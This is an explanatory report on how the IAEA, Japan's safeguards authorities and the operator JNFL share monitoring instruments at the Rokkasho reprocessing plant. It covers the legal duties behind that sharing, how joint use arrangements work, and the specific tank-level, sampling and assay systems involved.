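# Safeguards instruments shared by the IAEA and Japan at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant

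## The plant, the parties and the reasons for sharing instruments

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant is in Aomori Prefecture, in the north of Japan's main island. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) is building it to recover plutonium and uranium from the used fuel of Japan's power reactors. Plutonium can also be used in bombs, so the plant is inspected by both the Japanese government and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In parts of the plant both inspectorates read the same sensors, some of which belong to JNFL, the company under inspection. Sensors have also been proposed for AI data centres, and a national regulator and an international body might one day want to read the same ones, though no such international body exists yet.

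### Why a reprocessing plant is hard to verify

Fuel reaches the plant as assemblies, long bundles of metal-clad rods that an inspector can count and identify individually. Machines in a shielded cell chop the assemblies into pieces, and hot nitric acid dissolves the fuel out of the cladding. Solvents then separate the uranium and plutonium from the intensely radioactive waste, which the plant solidifies in glass. Later steps separate the two metals, mix some uranium back into the plutonium and convert the mixture into mixed-oxide (MOX) powder. A second factory beside the plant, J-MOX, is to press that powder into new reactor fuel.

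Inspectors can no longer count items after the shear, because the plutonium is then a liquid in tanks and pipes behind thick concrete, and later a powder. They can learn how much there is only by measuring volumes, weights and concentrations, each with some error, and a little always escapes measurement. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, recount that the IAEA became aware that the operator of a small German plant in Karlsruhe was filtering its samples before analysis, so nobody measured the plutonium in the undissolved specks. They think the quantities were certainly very small, but virtually impossible to determine.

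The IAEA judges such a plant by a few standard measures. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive; for plutonium it is 8 kilograms. *Timeliness* is the speed with which inspectors should notice that such an amount has gone: one month for plutonium that a plant has already separated, including fresh MOX, and three months for plutonium still locked in spent fuel. *Material unaccounted for*, usually shortened to MUF, is the gap between what the books predict and what a stocktaking finds:

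MUF = (opening inventory + material received − material sent out) − closing inventory

Even an honest operator almost never gets a MUF of zero, because every term carries measurement error. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than those errors can explain, which is harder at a large plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) summarises JNFL's operating plan, which pairs 400 tonnes of fuel a year with 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. At that ratio, the plant would separate about 6.4 tonnes of plutonium a year at its full capacity of 800 tonnes of heavy metal (the uranium and plutonium in the fuel).

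The IAEA's working standard for reprocessing plants is a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent of throughput. One per cent of 6.4 tonnes is 64 kilograms, or eight significant quantities. To detect a loss 95 times in 100 with false alarms only 5 times in 100, inspectors need the loss to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, or some 210 kilograms with one balance a year. Closing the books every month reduces this to roughly 18 kilograms, ignoring the error in measuring what is in the tanks at each stocktaking. That is still more than twice the 8-kilogram goal, and someone who took a little each month could stay below the alarm level for a long time. These figures are rough, and a plant that measured better than the standard could detect proportionally smaller losses. Because of these limits, the IAEA does not rely on the books alone at Rokkasho. It also uses cameras, radiation detectors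 and continuous readings from the tanks, which can reveal a movement of solution whether or not the accounts balance. The accounting and monitoring together require a great many instruments.

Inspectors had gained little experience at this scale from earlier plants. The Karlsruhe plant handled about 30 tonnes of fuel a year and made some 300 kilograms of plutonium, and it needed inspectors on duty or on call around the clock. Rokkasho's design capacity is about 27 times as large. Ehinger and Johnson describe a similar concern about the Barnwell plant, which the United States built in the 1970s to process 5 tonnes a day for 200 to 250 days a year and closed in 1983 after a change of policy on commercial reprocessing. Older plants had worked in short campaigns, with a pause after each to account for the material, but a large plant that runs continuously has no such pauses.

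### The four parties

JNFL owns and operates the plant. It measures its own nuclear material and keeps the accounts. Japanese law requires it to report to the government on the plant's design and operation, its stocks and every change in them.

The Japan Safeguards Office (JSGO) receives those reports. It runs the State System of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material, or State system, which is Japan's own bookkeeping and inspection of nuclear material. JSGO is part of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which took over safeguards from the science ministry in April 2013. The NRA is also Japan's nuclear safety regulator, so it both helps the IAEA verify Rokkasho and is now deciding whether the plant is safe enough to open.

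Much of the daily work falls to the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a foundation dating from 1972. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) lists about 160 staff and a fiscal 2018 budget of 3.1 billion yen, most of it from the government. NMCC validates and corrects operators' accounting reports, evaluates their material unaccounted for (MUF), and since January 2000 has carried out State inspections on the government's behalf. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's findings for 2022 show that reprocessing sites took 770 of the 1,796 person-days Japan spent on national inspections that year, and that NMCC inspectors worked 756 of those 770. Rokkasho was not reprocessing at the time, and the only other large reprocessing site, at Tokai, was being dismantled. Reprocessing sites held about 30.7 tonnes of plutonium, presumably most of it still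 inside spent fuel.

NMCC processes JNFL's figures and JSGO consolidates them. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs then sends them to the IAEA as Japan's declaration, the formal statement of how much nuclear material is where. IAEA inspectors go to the plant to test the declaration, and Japanese inspectors go with them. In a 2008 brochure, NMCC described the State inspectors' activities as essentially mirroring those of their IAEA counterparts. The two sides have also run a joint laboratory at the plant since 2005, where both analyse samples and each is meant to reach its own conclusion.

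The IAEA's counterpart in this chain is Japan, not JNFL, so if JNFL reported a false figure and the State system missed it, the figure would reach the IAEA as a Japanese declaration. The IAEA also has to allow for the possibility that the State itself is cheating, perhaps with the operator's help. It has never accused Japan of this, and has concluded every year since 2003 that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. But verification that worked only with honest governments would be of little use, so the IAEA cannot simply adopt the results of Japanese inspections, however good they are.

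### Two duties that pull against each other

The legal basis for safeguards at Rokkasho is an agreement between Japan and the IAEA, in force since 2 December 1977 and published as INFCIRC/255. Japan had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons the year before, and the treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The negotiators worked from INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for such agreements. Two paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 matter most for shared instruments.

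Under paragraph 7, the State must set up and maintain its own system of accounting and control, and the IAEA must apply safeguards in a way that lets it verify that system's findings. The IAEA's verification must include "independent measurements and observations" and take due account of the technical effectiveness of the State's system.

Paragraph 31, by contrast, requires the IAEA to "make full use" of the State's system in its verification and to avoid unnecessary duplication of the State's accounting and control work. Japan's agreement has counterparts to both paragraphs, so the IAEA must make full use of Japan's system while giving its other member states a check that does not depend on it.

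At a plant like Rokkasho, the two duties can conflict over a single sensor. If the IAEA and JSGO both need to know the level of solution in a tank, separate gauges would most clearly satisfy paragraph 7. But they look much like the duplication that the IAEA is to avoid under paragraph 31, and the operator would have to find room for both. One gauge serving both inspectorates solves that, but somebody then has to show that the reading is still an independent measurement when another party installed, owns or maintains the device. Sharing is ruled out if "independent" means separate hardware. If it means that the IAEA can satisfy itself that nobody has altered the reading, sharing becomes an engineering problem that may be solvable. Practice at Rokkasho follows this looser meaning. The IAEA sets out the terms of each case in a joint use arrangement, which its head of safeguards must approve.

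### From watching the operator's dials to LASCAR

Inspectors relied on operators' instruments long before there were rules for doing so. The IAEA's first inspections of a reprocessing plant were in 1969 at West Valley, New York, where inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and recorded the readings from the operator's instruments. Ehinger and Johnson trace this practice to commerce. Electricity companies that sent fuel to West Valley paid their bills based on those measurements, and they usually hired independent agents to observe the measuring. The agents later began taking diluted samples to their own laboratories, and the IAEA eventually did the same.

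At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied by hand the traces that strip-chart recorders drew for 25 tanks. This too was operator's data, and nothing guaranteed that it was genuine. Ehinger and Johnson argue that it was still useful, because a cheat would have had to falsify many charts by hand and keep them consistent with one another. That is a fair point about paper charts, but it applies poorly to a modern plant, where the readings pass through computers and someone with access to the software could in principle alter all of them at once. Ehinger and Johnson also report that the early inspections repeatedly showed that the IAEA made too few measurements of its own and arrived too late. Operators at the time had to notify the IAEA of a new plant only six months before it started up, when the concrete had already set and any extra equipment had to be retrofitted.

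*Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), by JNFL and Orano staff, dates the first safeguards discussions with the IAEA to 1988, five years before construction started. No model or guideline existed for a plant of this size, so a multinational forum, Large Scale Reprocessing Plant Safeguards (LASCAR), met from 1988 to 1992 to develop one.

LASCAR preferred that inspectorates have their own instruments, independent of the operator. It accepted the use of the operator's instruments where space or money ran short, provided the inspectors could authenticate the data by establishing that a reading came from the stated sensor and that nobody had changed it. Space would often be short in a plant full of shielded cells, with little room for extra pipes and cables.

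JNFL accepted this concession and designed around it. The company, the State and the IAEA studied how inspectors could use the operator's own measurement systems, and settled on signal splitting, in which a second line carries an authenticated copy of the signal from JNFL's sensor to the inspectors. JNFL also studied how to include the inspectors' requirements in the process design from the start, partly to cut the cost of installing and maintaining safeguards equipment. The company had an obvious interest in having fewer outside instruments in its cells, so its account of the results as effective, efficient and credible is not independent.

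Safeguards at the plant began on 31 March 2006, the year JNFL started test runs with spent fuel. On 4 June 2008 the IAEA approved an integrated safeguards approach for Rokkasho. Integrated safeguards are a lighter, less predictable inspection regime that the IAEA offers to a country after concluding that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Japan had been moving to this regime since September 2004.

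### A plant still unfinished

None of this equipment has yet been used with the plant running at full capacity. Japan Nuclear Fuel (JNFL) began construction in 1993, according to the company history in its *原子燃料サイクル施設の現状* (2026). Japan introduced stricter safety rules in 2013, after the 2011 earthquake and the Fukushima accident, and JNFL did not get its permit under them until 2020. The NRA has been reviewing the detailed design since 2021. Experience with shared instruments at Rokkasho therefore comes from the fuel storage pools, test runs and long periods of standstill, and it is limited evidence of how they would perform in steady commercial production.

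JNFL has moved the completion date 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The current target is the end of fiscal 2026 (31 March 2027). In June 2025 a JNFL spokesperson told The Japan Times that the company was "now confident to a certain degree" of meeting it. But in May 2026 Jiji Press quoted the governor of Aomori, Soichiro Miyashita, as saying that completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the central government insisted that the deadline stood. In July he called for a new, more achievable schedule, according to Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026).

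The documents give his view some support. JNFL reported in *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年6月8日時点）* (2026) that on 8 June 2026 it had finished explaining its design rules to the NRA's reviewers and allowed itself three to four months to prepare an amended application. Four days later Kansai Electric Power, one of its customers, told Fukui Prefecture in *使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況に関する福井県へのご報告* (2026) that the target was unchanged, because JNFL would run several remaining jobs in parallel with its accident drills. By 28 July JNFL was still drafting supporting documents and had not yet applied to change its operating safety rules, according to its *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年7月28日時点）* (2026). At a review meeting on 7 September the reviewers told the company to keep working towards the amended application, according to the NRA's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026). Approval, construction work, inspections and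 drills all had to follow within about seven months. That is possible in theory, but a 28th postponement looks more likely.

Even on JNFL's own schedule, the plant will reprocess no fuel in fiscal 2026. The national planning table, *使用済燃料再処理等実施中期計画の変更について*, lists 70 tonnes for fiscal 2027 and 170 tonnes for fiscal 2028, and JNFL plans to reprocess 400 tonnes, half the design capacity, in fiscal 2030. The first 70 tonnes would yield about 0.6 tonnes of plutonium, or 75 significant quantities.

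## The rules of a joint use arrangement

The IAEA's current safeguards glossary (2022) defines a joint use arrangement as a set of documents covering the procedures for the equipment and any extra measures that keep the IAEA's work and conclusions independent. The other party can be a government, a regional authority such as Euratom (the European Union's nuclear inspectorate) or a plant operator.

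The glossary gives definitions but little detail. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, a talk by Tolk and Zendel (2009), covers the requirements of such an arrangement much more fully. Tolk worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and Zendel at the IAEA. The talk describes general practice and does not give the terms for any particular instrument at Rokkasho.

### The case for sharing and the case against

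The strongest reason to share instruments is that the IAEA may have no other way to get the data. Tokai, Japan's earlier and smaller reprocessing plant, started up in 1978 with little thought for inspectors, and Ehinger and Johnson concluded from experience there that adding data lines to a finished plant is nearly impossible. Inspectors who cannot run a cable to a tank may still be able to read a gauge that the operator has already wired.

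Sharing can also save the IAEA money and effort. The tanks need calibration no matter who reads them, and the operator and the inspectors can use the same calibration equipment.

Operators may find safeguards less of a burden if their own equipment does some of the measuring. In *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) considered an encapsulation plant, where machines load spent fuel into canisters for permanent burial. The plant's hoists and cranes could weigh what they lift, and the IAEA could match the weights with the direction of travel to follow each fuel assembly and canister through the building. The IAEA might then need fewer or shorter inspections. The proposal was based on a Swedish design, and the operator would already be collecting the data for its own purposes. The remaining benefit Tolk and Zendel identify is a lower radiation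 dose, since one detector beside a shielded cell needs fewer service visits than two.

Sharing can cast doubt on the IAEA's independence even when nobody cheats. Rokkasho's input accountability tank is where the plant makes its first accurate measurement of dissolved fuel. Instruments there calculate the liquid's level from the pressure needed to bubble air through thin tubes dipped into it. The designers put sheaths around the tubes to keep them steady during stirring, but tests before start-up showed that air was collecting under the sheaths and distorting the pressure readings. The Japanese side had earlier built an exact copy of the tank to study its behaviour, but the flaw still reached the real plant. JNFL had to cut the sheaths away at the IAEA's request, which Ehinger and Johnson say took a great deal of time and money. Two parties reading the pressure through those tubes would have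 got the same wrong answer, so their agreement would not have shown that the measurement was right.

Data integrity is a separate concern, because a signal from an operator's sensor passes through the operator's building on the operator's cable, and someone could change it on the way. To reduce this risk, Sandia built a device that copies the data stream byte by byte, as close to the sensor as possible, and sends the copy to the inspectors. Finch and colleagues report a field test of the device at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in England. The device cannot protect the signal between the sensor and the point where it makes the copy.

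A partner also learns things about a shared instrument that would help it cheat. For example, if the operator can see when a motion sensor switches on a camera, it can find out by trial how much movement goes unnoticed, so Tolk and Zendel want the trigger signal disguised. A partner with a live feed from an instrument will also know at once when the instrument has stopped working and the IAEA cannot see.

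Protecting a shared sensor may cost more than a separate instrument would. The sensor and its cables need housings that show any tampering, and inspectors have to check the housings. Long cables could take a lot of checking, so Tolk and Zendel recommend keeping the protected surface as small as possible. Finch and colleagues note that some operator data are commercially sensitive. They think weights and movements at an encapsulation plant probably are not, but data from a reprocessing plant are more likely to be, because operators often treat information about the chemical process as proprietary.

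Tolk and Zendel call sharing "the only viable solution" for meeting the IAEA's goals at increasingly automated plants. This seems too strong, because they also warn that authentication may make a shared instrument more expensive than a separate one. LASCAR makes a narrower and more convincing case for sharing when space or money is short, and sharing makes little sense where a wall-mounted camera would be enough.

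### From design to approval

Tolk and Zendel want the IAEA involved while engineers are still designing the plant and the instrument. Adding authentication to a finished design has proved expensive and may sometimes be impossible. In 1987, the IAEA began a 28-item improvement plan at Tokai that took about ten years. Ehinger and Johnson describe the earlier attempts to retrofit safeguards there as either unusable or inadequate.

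Safeguards planning at Rokkasho started earlier but still ran into trouble. The IAEA formally set up a project office for the plant in 1991, two years before construction began, and received preliminary design information very early. But it could not yet say what it needed, and JNFL's contracts made the design very hard to change. The project office also had five heads between 1991 and 2006. Early involvement therefore helps only if the inspectors can already specify what they need and the operator's contracts allow design changes.

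The IAEA now publishes guidance for plant designers. Its glossary refers to a 2019 guide on reprocessing plants, and its *Publications advanced search* lists a 2025 guide on radioactive waste programmes. The IAEA describes its guides on spent fuel and waste as introductory, so designers still have to settle the details of a shared instrument with the inspectors.

Once built, the instrument must pass two checks that apply to all IAEA equipment. The first, validation, establishes that it works as designed, safely and securely. Even if each of its parts has already been validated, the assembled system must be validated as a whole. The second, authorisation, establishes that its results are good enough for the inspection task. It includes a vulnerability assessment, in which the IAEA, outside experts or both look for weaknesses in the instrument's security.

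According to Tolk and Zendel, a shared instrument needs a further assessment of the system as the parties will use it. The ordinary assessment may not cover a partner who receives the data, knows how the instrument performs and helps maintain it. The assessors have to treat that partner as a possible adversary with the resources of a national government. A detector that is secure in a locked IAEA cabinet could fail this assessment once the operator receives its data.

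Under the IAEA's 2022 definitions, authorisation of joint use equipment now includes the specific case of sharing and holds only for the scenarios described in the arrangement. On that wording, permission to share a detector with JSGO would not automatically allow the IAEA to share the same model with JNFL.

The last step is approval by the Deputy Director General who heads IAEA safeguards. Tolk and Zendel stated this rule in 2009. Finch and colleagues described it again in 2019, along with an independent vulnerability assessment, and added that all the parties sharing an instrument must be covered. For a gauge at Rokkasho that the IAEA, JSGO and JNFL all read, this would mean all three.

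### What the partner gives up

Once the arrangement is in force, the instrument stays under seal, and the partner can physically access it only when the IAEA is present. The seals may be the IAEA's own or common seals, which belong to both sides. Some seals are single-use and carry unique markings, while others contain electronics that log every opening and closing. The IAEA and its partner can agree on how to check a seal that the IAEA has approved for joint use. Sensitive design documents at Rokkasho are also kept under both IAEA and State seal, in a controlled area of the plant, so neither side can consult them without the other knowing.

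The partner also loses control of the software. The IAEA must approve and install every upgrade and security patch, so if the partner discovers a flaw, the instrument may run with a known weakness until the IAEA fixes it. For the IAEA, letting the partner install patches would be worse, because anyone who can install a patch can also install a program that reports false readings.

Tolk and Zendel leave calibration and routine maintenance to the individual arrangement. They matter as much as the seals, because a bad calibration distorts every later reading without anyone opening the box. To calibrate a tank, technicians add liquid in measured amounts and record the pressure at each step, which gives them an equation for turning pressure into volume. JNFL had to do this for hundreds of vessels at Rokkasho. The IAEA decided that slightly fewer than 100 of them mattered for safeguards and divided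 these by importance:

- For the less important vessels, it took the data JNFL had collected and derived its own equations from them.
- For the more important ones, inspectors watched at least one calibration run and recorded the data independently.
- For the most important, they fully inspected three runs.

Ehinger and Johnson call the work cumbersome and slow. Some of it took place inside cells that the operator would later close permanently, which makes it difficult to repeat.

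All the dissolved plutonium passes through the input tank, so if the tank's calibration understated the volume by 1 per cent, the accounts would miss 1 per cent of the plutonium, or about 64 kilograms a year at full capacity. JNFL and the inspectors would still agree on the figure because they would be using the same equation. Inspectors could compare it with the reactor owner's calculation of the fuel's plutonium content, but such calculations are a known source of discrepancies. At Tokai, the IAEA learned that it needed a calibration system that both sides could use throughout the plant's life.

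The partner's access to data is also limited. It may have to wait for readings and may never receive some of them.

### When an instrument fails while the plant is running

Tolk and Zendel acknowledge that sealing "may cause operational issues" when equipment fails, but they do not discuss what the operator should do. If a shared gauge stopped working at night while solution was flowing through the tank, JNFL might need the reading to run the process. Its technicians might not be allowed to open the housing, even if they had a spare part.

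How long an operator waits for someone to break a seal depends on where the nearest inspector is. When Tokai was operating, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of the three daily shifts, so help would have been close. But a major purpose of unattended instruments is to reduce the number of inspectors on site, and with fewer inspectors an operator may have to wait longer. The IAEA notes that remote data links allow some remote maintenance, though someone still has to replace a broken sensor in person.

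The glossary recognises that a seal may break by accident or in an emergency, and that the IAEA and the State may agree to allow a seal's removal after advance notice. Unless they have agreed otherwise, the IAEA must be told by the fastest means available. A broken seal is therefore not treated as proof of theft, and the IAEA resolves the matter by verifying the nuclear material.

If an instrument fails, inspectors can measure a sealed container again. A tank in a running plant is much harder to remeasure because the solution has moved on by the time they arrive, so the IAEA would have to reconstruct what happened from other tanks, samples and cameras. The IAEA also needs early warning of faults to meet its one-month goal for separated plutonium. Instruments regularly send state-of-health data, which show whether they are working and are meant to reveal faults in time for a repair. Where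 material is difficult to verify, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures in case one fails.

Signal splitting, the method JNFL chose, reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the fault is on the inspectors' branch, JNFL should still get its own reading. A fault in the sensor would cut off the reading for both JNFL and the inspectors. JNFL would also know immediately that the inspectors had lost the reading, so the arrangement needs to specify who responds, how quickly, and what the IAEA will rely on until the repair is finished.

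### How much weight the data can bear

If an instrument meets all the joint-use requirements, the IAEA can use its readings as independent measurements, even if the operator owns the instrument. According to the IAEA, if someone has compromised a security-critical component, the IAEA cannot authenticate the data or base safeguards conclusions on them. This applies even if the data look plausible.

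Some useful instruments cannot meet every requirement. According to Tolk and Zendel, the IAEA may use them if the parties agree, case by case, on additional measures that make up for the shortcoming. The measures must still establish that the data are authentic, so a promise of more inspections alone cannot make up for an unprotected signal.

For example, inspectors cannot regularly examine a housing around a tube in a tank, because the cell is intensely radioactive. Ehinger and Johnson report that detailed analysis of the data can often show whether the tubes and their air flows are still intact. When a pump empties one tank into another, the measured fall in the first should match the measured rise in the second, and a blocked or altered tube would probably cause a mismatch. This evidence is indirect, and it is weaker if one person can alter the readings from both tanks.

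Tolk and Zendel say the IAEA may treat data it cannot authenticate at all as additional information and check whether they are consistent with everything else. The strip charts at Karlsruhe were data of this kind, and inspectors used them several times to resolve discrepancies or to confirm what the operator had declared. If a chart contradicts a declaration, something is wrong with one of them, but agreement shows only that the operator's information is consistent, because both come from the operator.

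The same gauge could fall into any of these categories. Its readings can support a conclusion if the IAEA seals it and protects its signal, but they are only a consistency check if JNFL can open it whenever it likes, however accurate the gauge is.

### Which rules are confirmed as current

The IAEA planned four guides on safeguards practice, including a newer and fuller one on collaborative approaches, which an IAEA presentation dated to 2015. *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL* (Johnson, Iwamoto et al., 2016) described that guide as still under preparation and named Rokkasho as one of the cases that had contributed to it. As of December 2025, the IAEA's *Guidance Documents* page listed the other three guides but not the collaborative one, which is also missing from the publications listed in the 2022 glossary. The IAEA most likely never published it.

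This leaves the rules with uneven support:

| Rule | Most recent support | Current? |
|---|---|---|
| Documents set the procedures and protect the IAEA's independence | IAEA, 2022 | Confirmed |
| Authorisation covers one specific case of sharing | IAEA, 2022 | Confirmed |
| Data from a compromised instrument cannot support conclusions | IAEA, 2022 | Confirmed |
| The shared use gets its own vulnerability assessment | Finch and colleagues, 2019 | Probably, perhaps now within authorisation |
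| The Deputy Director General approves each arrangement | Finch and colleagues, 2019 | Probably |
| The partner cannot open the instrument without the IAEA | Tolk and Zendel, 2009 | Likely, but unconfirmed |
| Only the IAEA installs patches | Tolk and Zendel, 2009 | Likely, but unconfirmed |
| Untrusted operator data can serve as a consistency check | Tolk and Zendel, 2009 | Likely, but unconfirmed |

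The glossary has no legal status, so even its confirmed entries are only definitions. The rules on access and patches affect a partner most, but their supporting sources are the oldest. Still, the IAEA could hardly have relaxed these rules much while refusing to use data from compromised instruments. If JNFL could open a housing alone or load its own software, the IAEA would have trouble showing that the instrument had not been compromised.

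## Which instruments are shared, and by whom

Ehinger and Johnson listed the safeguards systems installed at Rokkasho in an appendix to their December 2009 report. Of the 19 entries, the IAEA and the State share 12, and they share another five with JNFL. The IAEA does not share one of the remaining two with anyone, and the other is software for analysing tank data. Most entries cover several devices, since the plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance camera systems. Fifteen of the 19 run unattended.

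The table is in the order that material moves through the plant, with waste at the end. Hulls are the leftover pieces of cladding. Gloveboxes are sealed cabinets for handling plutonium powder.

| System | What it measures | Unattended? | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Spent Fuel Verification System (ISVS) | Fuel assemblies arriving and in the storage ponds | Yes | IAEA, State |
| Integrated Headend Verification System (IHVS) | Assemblies going to the shear; drums of hulls leaving | Yes | IAEA, State |
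| Solution Measurement and Monitoring System, type 1 (SMMS-1) | Level, volume and density in the 12 most important vessels | Yes | IAEA, State |
| Solution Measurement and Monitoring System, type 2 (SMMS-2) | The same in 80 less important vessels | Yes | IAEA, State, JNFL |
| Solution Monitoring Software (SMS) | Analyses data from SMMS-1 and SMMS-2 | Software | IAEA inspectors use it |
| Automatic Sampling Authentication System (ASAS) | Path of sample vials from the tanks to the inspectors' laboratory | Yes | IAEA, State |
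| Plutonium Inventory Measurement System (PIMS) | Plutonium in the powder gloveboxes | Yes | IAEA, State, JNFL |
| Temporary Canister Verification System (TCVS) | Plutonium in the temporary powder store | Yes | IAEA, State |
| Improved Plutonium Canister Assay System (iPCAS) | Plutonium in filled product canisters | Yes | IAEA, State |
| iPCAS Load Cells (IPLC) | Weight of product canisters | Yes | IAEA, State |
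| Directional Canister Passage Detectors (DCPD) | Canisters moving to the store | Yes | IAEA, State |
| MOX Storage Containment and Surveillance System (MSCS) | Entrances and interior of the MOX store | Yes | IAEA, State |
| Uranium Bottle Verification System (UBVS) | Weight and enrichment of uranium product | No | Not shared |
| Uranium Storage Containment and Surveillance (USCS) | Uranium bottles entering and staying in the store | Yes | IAEA, State |
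| Rokkasho Hulls Measurement System (RHMS) | Nuclear material left in the hulls | Yes | IAEA, State, JNFL |
| Vitrified Canister Assay System (VCAS) | Nuclear material in glass waste | Yes | IAEA, State |
| Waste Crate Assay System A (WCAS-A) | Nuclear material in low-activity waste crates | Yes | IAEA, State, JNFL |
| Waste Crate Assay System B (WCAS-B) | Small amounts of separated plutonium in waste crates | No | IAEA, State, JNFL |
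| High Resolution Gamma Spectrometry (HRGS) | Plutonium in waste drums from the powder area | No | IAEA, State |

The list is nearly 17 years old, and some of the equipment has changed since. *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System* (Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2014) describes new electronics and software for SMMS-1. JNFL later planned to replace ageing parts of PIMS. Neither project was about who shares the readings. The list also leaves out the joint laboratory. The Nuclear Material Control Center began providing technical support for the laboratory in April 2001 and still listed that support as a continuing task in June 2026.

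The last column suggests that JNFL takes part where it needs a reading to run its process and stays out of the product measurements that inspectors rely on most. Ehinger and Johnson give few reasons for individual choices, so this idea has to be checked against the systems themselves.

The spent fuel systems mostly follow this pattern. In the storage building, 12 wall-mounted cameras cover the ponds, and six underwater cameras show whether transport casks leave empty and whether anything is shielding the radiation detectors in the canals that the fuel passes through. The detectors record both neutrons and gamma rays because some irradiated scrap, such as the metal channel boxes that surround certain assemblies, gives off gamma rays but no neutrons. The combined signals also show whether fuel is entering or leaving.

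JNFL has no part in reading these signals, but further along, the inspectors use two of its cameras to read an assembly's serial number before the shear. Ehinger and Johnson describe these cameras as unauthenticated. JNFL's Kazunori Fujimaki (2006), in *六ヶ所再処理工場の保障措置システム*, describes a split signal from the operator's camera. Under the general rules for joint use, the IAEA could treat unauthenticated pictures only as additional information. So a system that the table assigns to the IAEA and the State can still depend on the operator's hardware.

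### Two ways of reading a tank

The gauges measure the pressure needed to bubble air through a tank's dip tubes, which end at different depths. If P₁ is the pressure in the deeper tube, P₂ the pressure in the shallower one (both measured relative to the gas above the liquid), d the vertical distance between the two ends and g the acceleration due to gravity, then:

density = (P₁ − P₂) / (g × d)

level above the deeper end = P₁ / (g × density)

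The tank's calibration equation converts the level into a volume. Multiplying the volume by the density gives the mass of solution, and laboratory analysis of a sample shows how much of it is plutonium.

SMMS-1 takes these readings with the inspectors' own high-accuracy pressure gauges on the 12 most important vessels. These include the input accountability tank and, at the other end of the chemical process, the output accountability tank, where the plant last measures plutonium solution before turning it into powder. During commissioning, the system measured volume with an uncertainty of 0.05 per cent. At full capacity, an error of that size, always in the same direction, would amount to about 3.2 kilograms of plutonium a year. This is less than half a significant quantity and a twentieth of the 64 kilograms implied by the IAEA's working standard of 1 per cent. Most of the uncertainty in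 the accounts must therefore come from other sources, such as sampling and analysis.

The IAEA's gauges are independent, but Plenteda and colleagues confirm that they connect directly to the operator's dip tubes. Anything that distorts the pressure inside a tube will therefore distort the inspectors' reading too, as the air trapped under the sheaths in the input tank did before start-up. SMMS-1 has some protection against this. Extra instruments measure the air flow in the tubes of the input and output tanks, where a wrong flow would distort the accounts most. Another sensor measures the pressure of the vapour in the concentrator, which boils down the plutonium solution.

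SMMS-2 covers 80 vessels and mostly uses ordinary industrial pressure gauges that belong to JNFL. It also includes temperature sensors, as well as neutron detectors on the extractors, where solvents separate the metals. A branch of each signal runs to an inspectors' cabinet in the same building and then to their computer. The inspectors must protect that branch against tampering, and they have no second gauge on the vessel to compare it with. All three parties receive the same wrong figure if a JNFL gauge drifts. Drift in an SMMS-1 gauge should not affect JNFL's own measurement, so comparing the two could expose the fault.

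SMMS-2 supports the idea that JNFL is included where it needs the data, since it could hardly run 80 vessels without knowing what was in them. But JNFL does not share SMMS-1, although it needs the volumes in the input and output tanks for its own accounts at least as much as the inspectors do. It presumably gets them from its own gauges on the same tubes. Sharing therefore depends on whether there is room for a second instrument as well as on need, and a pressure gauge outside the cell is much easier to duplicate than a tank or a set of tubes inside it.

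The inspectors analyse the data from all these vessels with the same software. It looks for events such as a tank filling or emptying, compares the shape of each event with a reference, and raises an alarm if they differ. It also calculates how much solution left one vessel and how much arrived in the next. For example, if a gauge on a split signal showed 5 cubic metres leaving a storage tank and the inspectors' own gauge showed only 4.8 arriving in the input tank, the inspectors would have to explain the difference. At least one of the two figures would have come from hardware that JNFL did not control. Transfers between two SMMS-2 vessels lack this outside check.

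Fujimaki says the main purpose of this monitoring is to confirm that the plant is running as its operator has declared. The monitoring also supports the accounts, helps the inspectors confirm that the plant's design has not changed, and provides a check on sampling. His diagram of the plant marks equipment that supplies volume data every three minutes.

The 2014 upgrade was to SMMS-1's data collection. Plenteda and colleagues describe several layers of backup and a portable system for calibrating the gauges in place. They count more than 90 vessels or extractors in total, in line with the 92 on the 2009 list. Inspectors thus have their own gauges on only about one vessel in eight. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) lists more equipment owned and controlled by inspectorates among the design improvements suggested by experience at Rokkasho.

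### Taking samples through JNFL's pipes

A gauge gives only the amount of solution, so inspectors need samples to find out how much plutonium it contains. Rokkasho has one automatic sampling network, which JNFL owns and the inspectors also use. Air pushes small containers through its aluminium pipes at 20 metres a second. Twenty-three remotely operated sampling benches in six buildings can each serve up to 24 vessels.

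The inspectors' samples follow this route:

1. The inspectors give JNFL a sampling schedule and load empty containers into their own feeding machine. Each container, or jug, holds a plastic vial from which the air has already been removed.
2. On JNFL's command, the machine sends a jug to the right bench, with switches in the pipes directing it.
3. At the bench, a needle pierces the seal of the vial, and the vacuum draws in solution from the selected vessel.
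4. The jug travels back through the pipes to the joint laboratory, which occupies a corner of JNFL's analysis building.

JNFL already had detectors along the pipes to check the jugs' routes and reveal jams. Each detector uses a light beam that a passing jug interrupts. The IAEA and the State added their own detectors at strategic points. The resulting system, ASAS, adds the inspectors' tracking to the operator's network.

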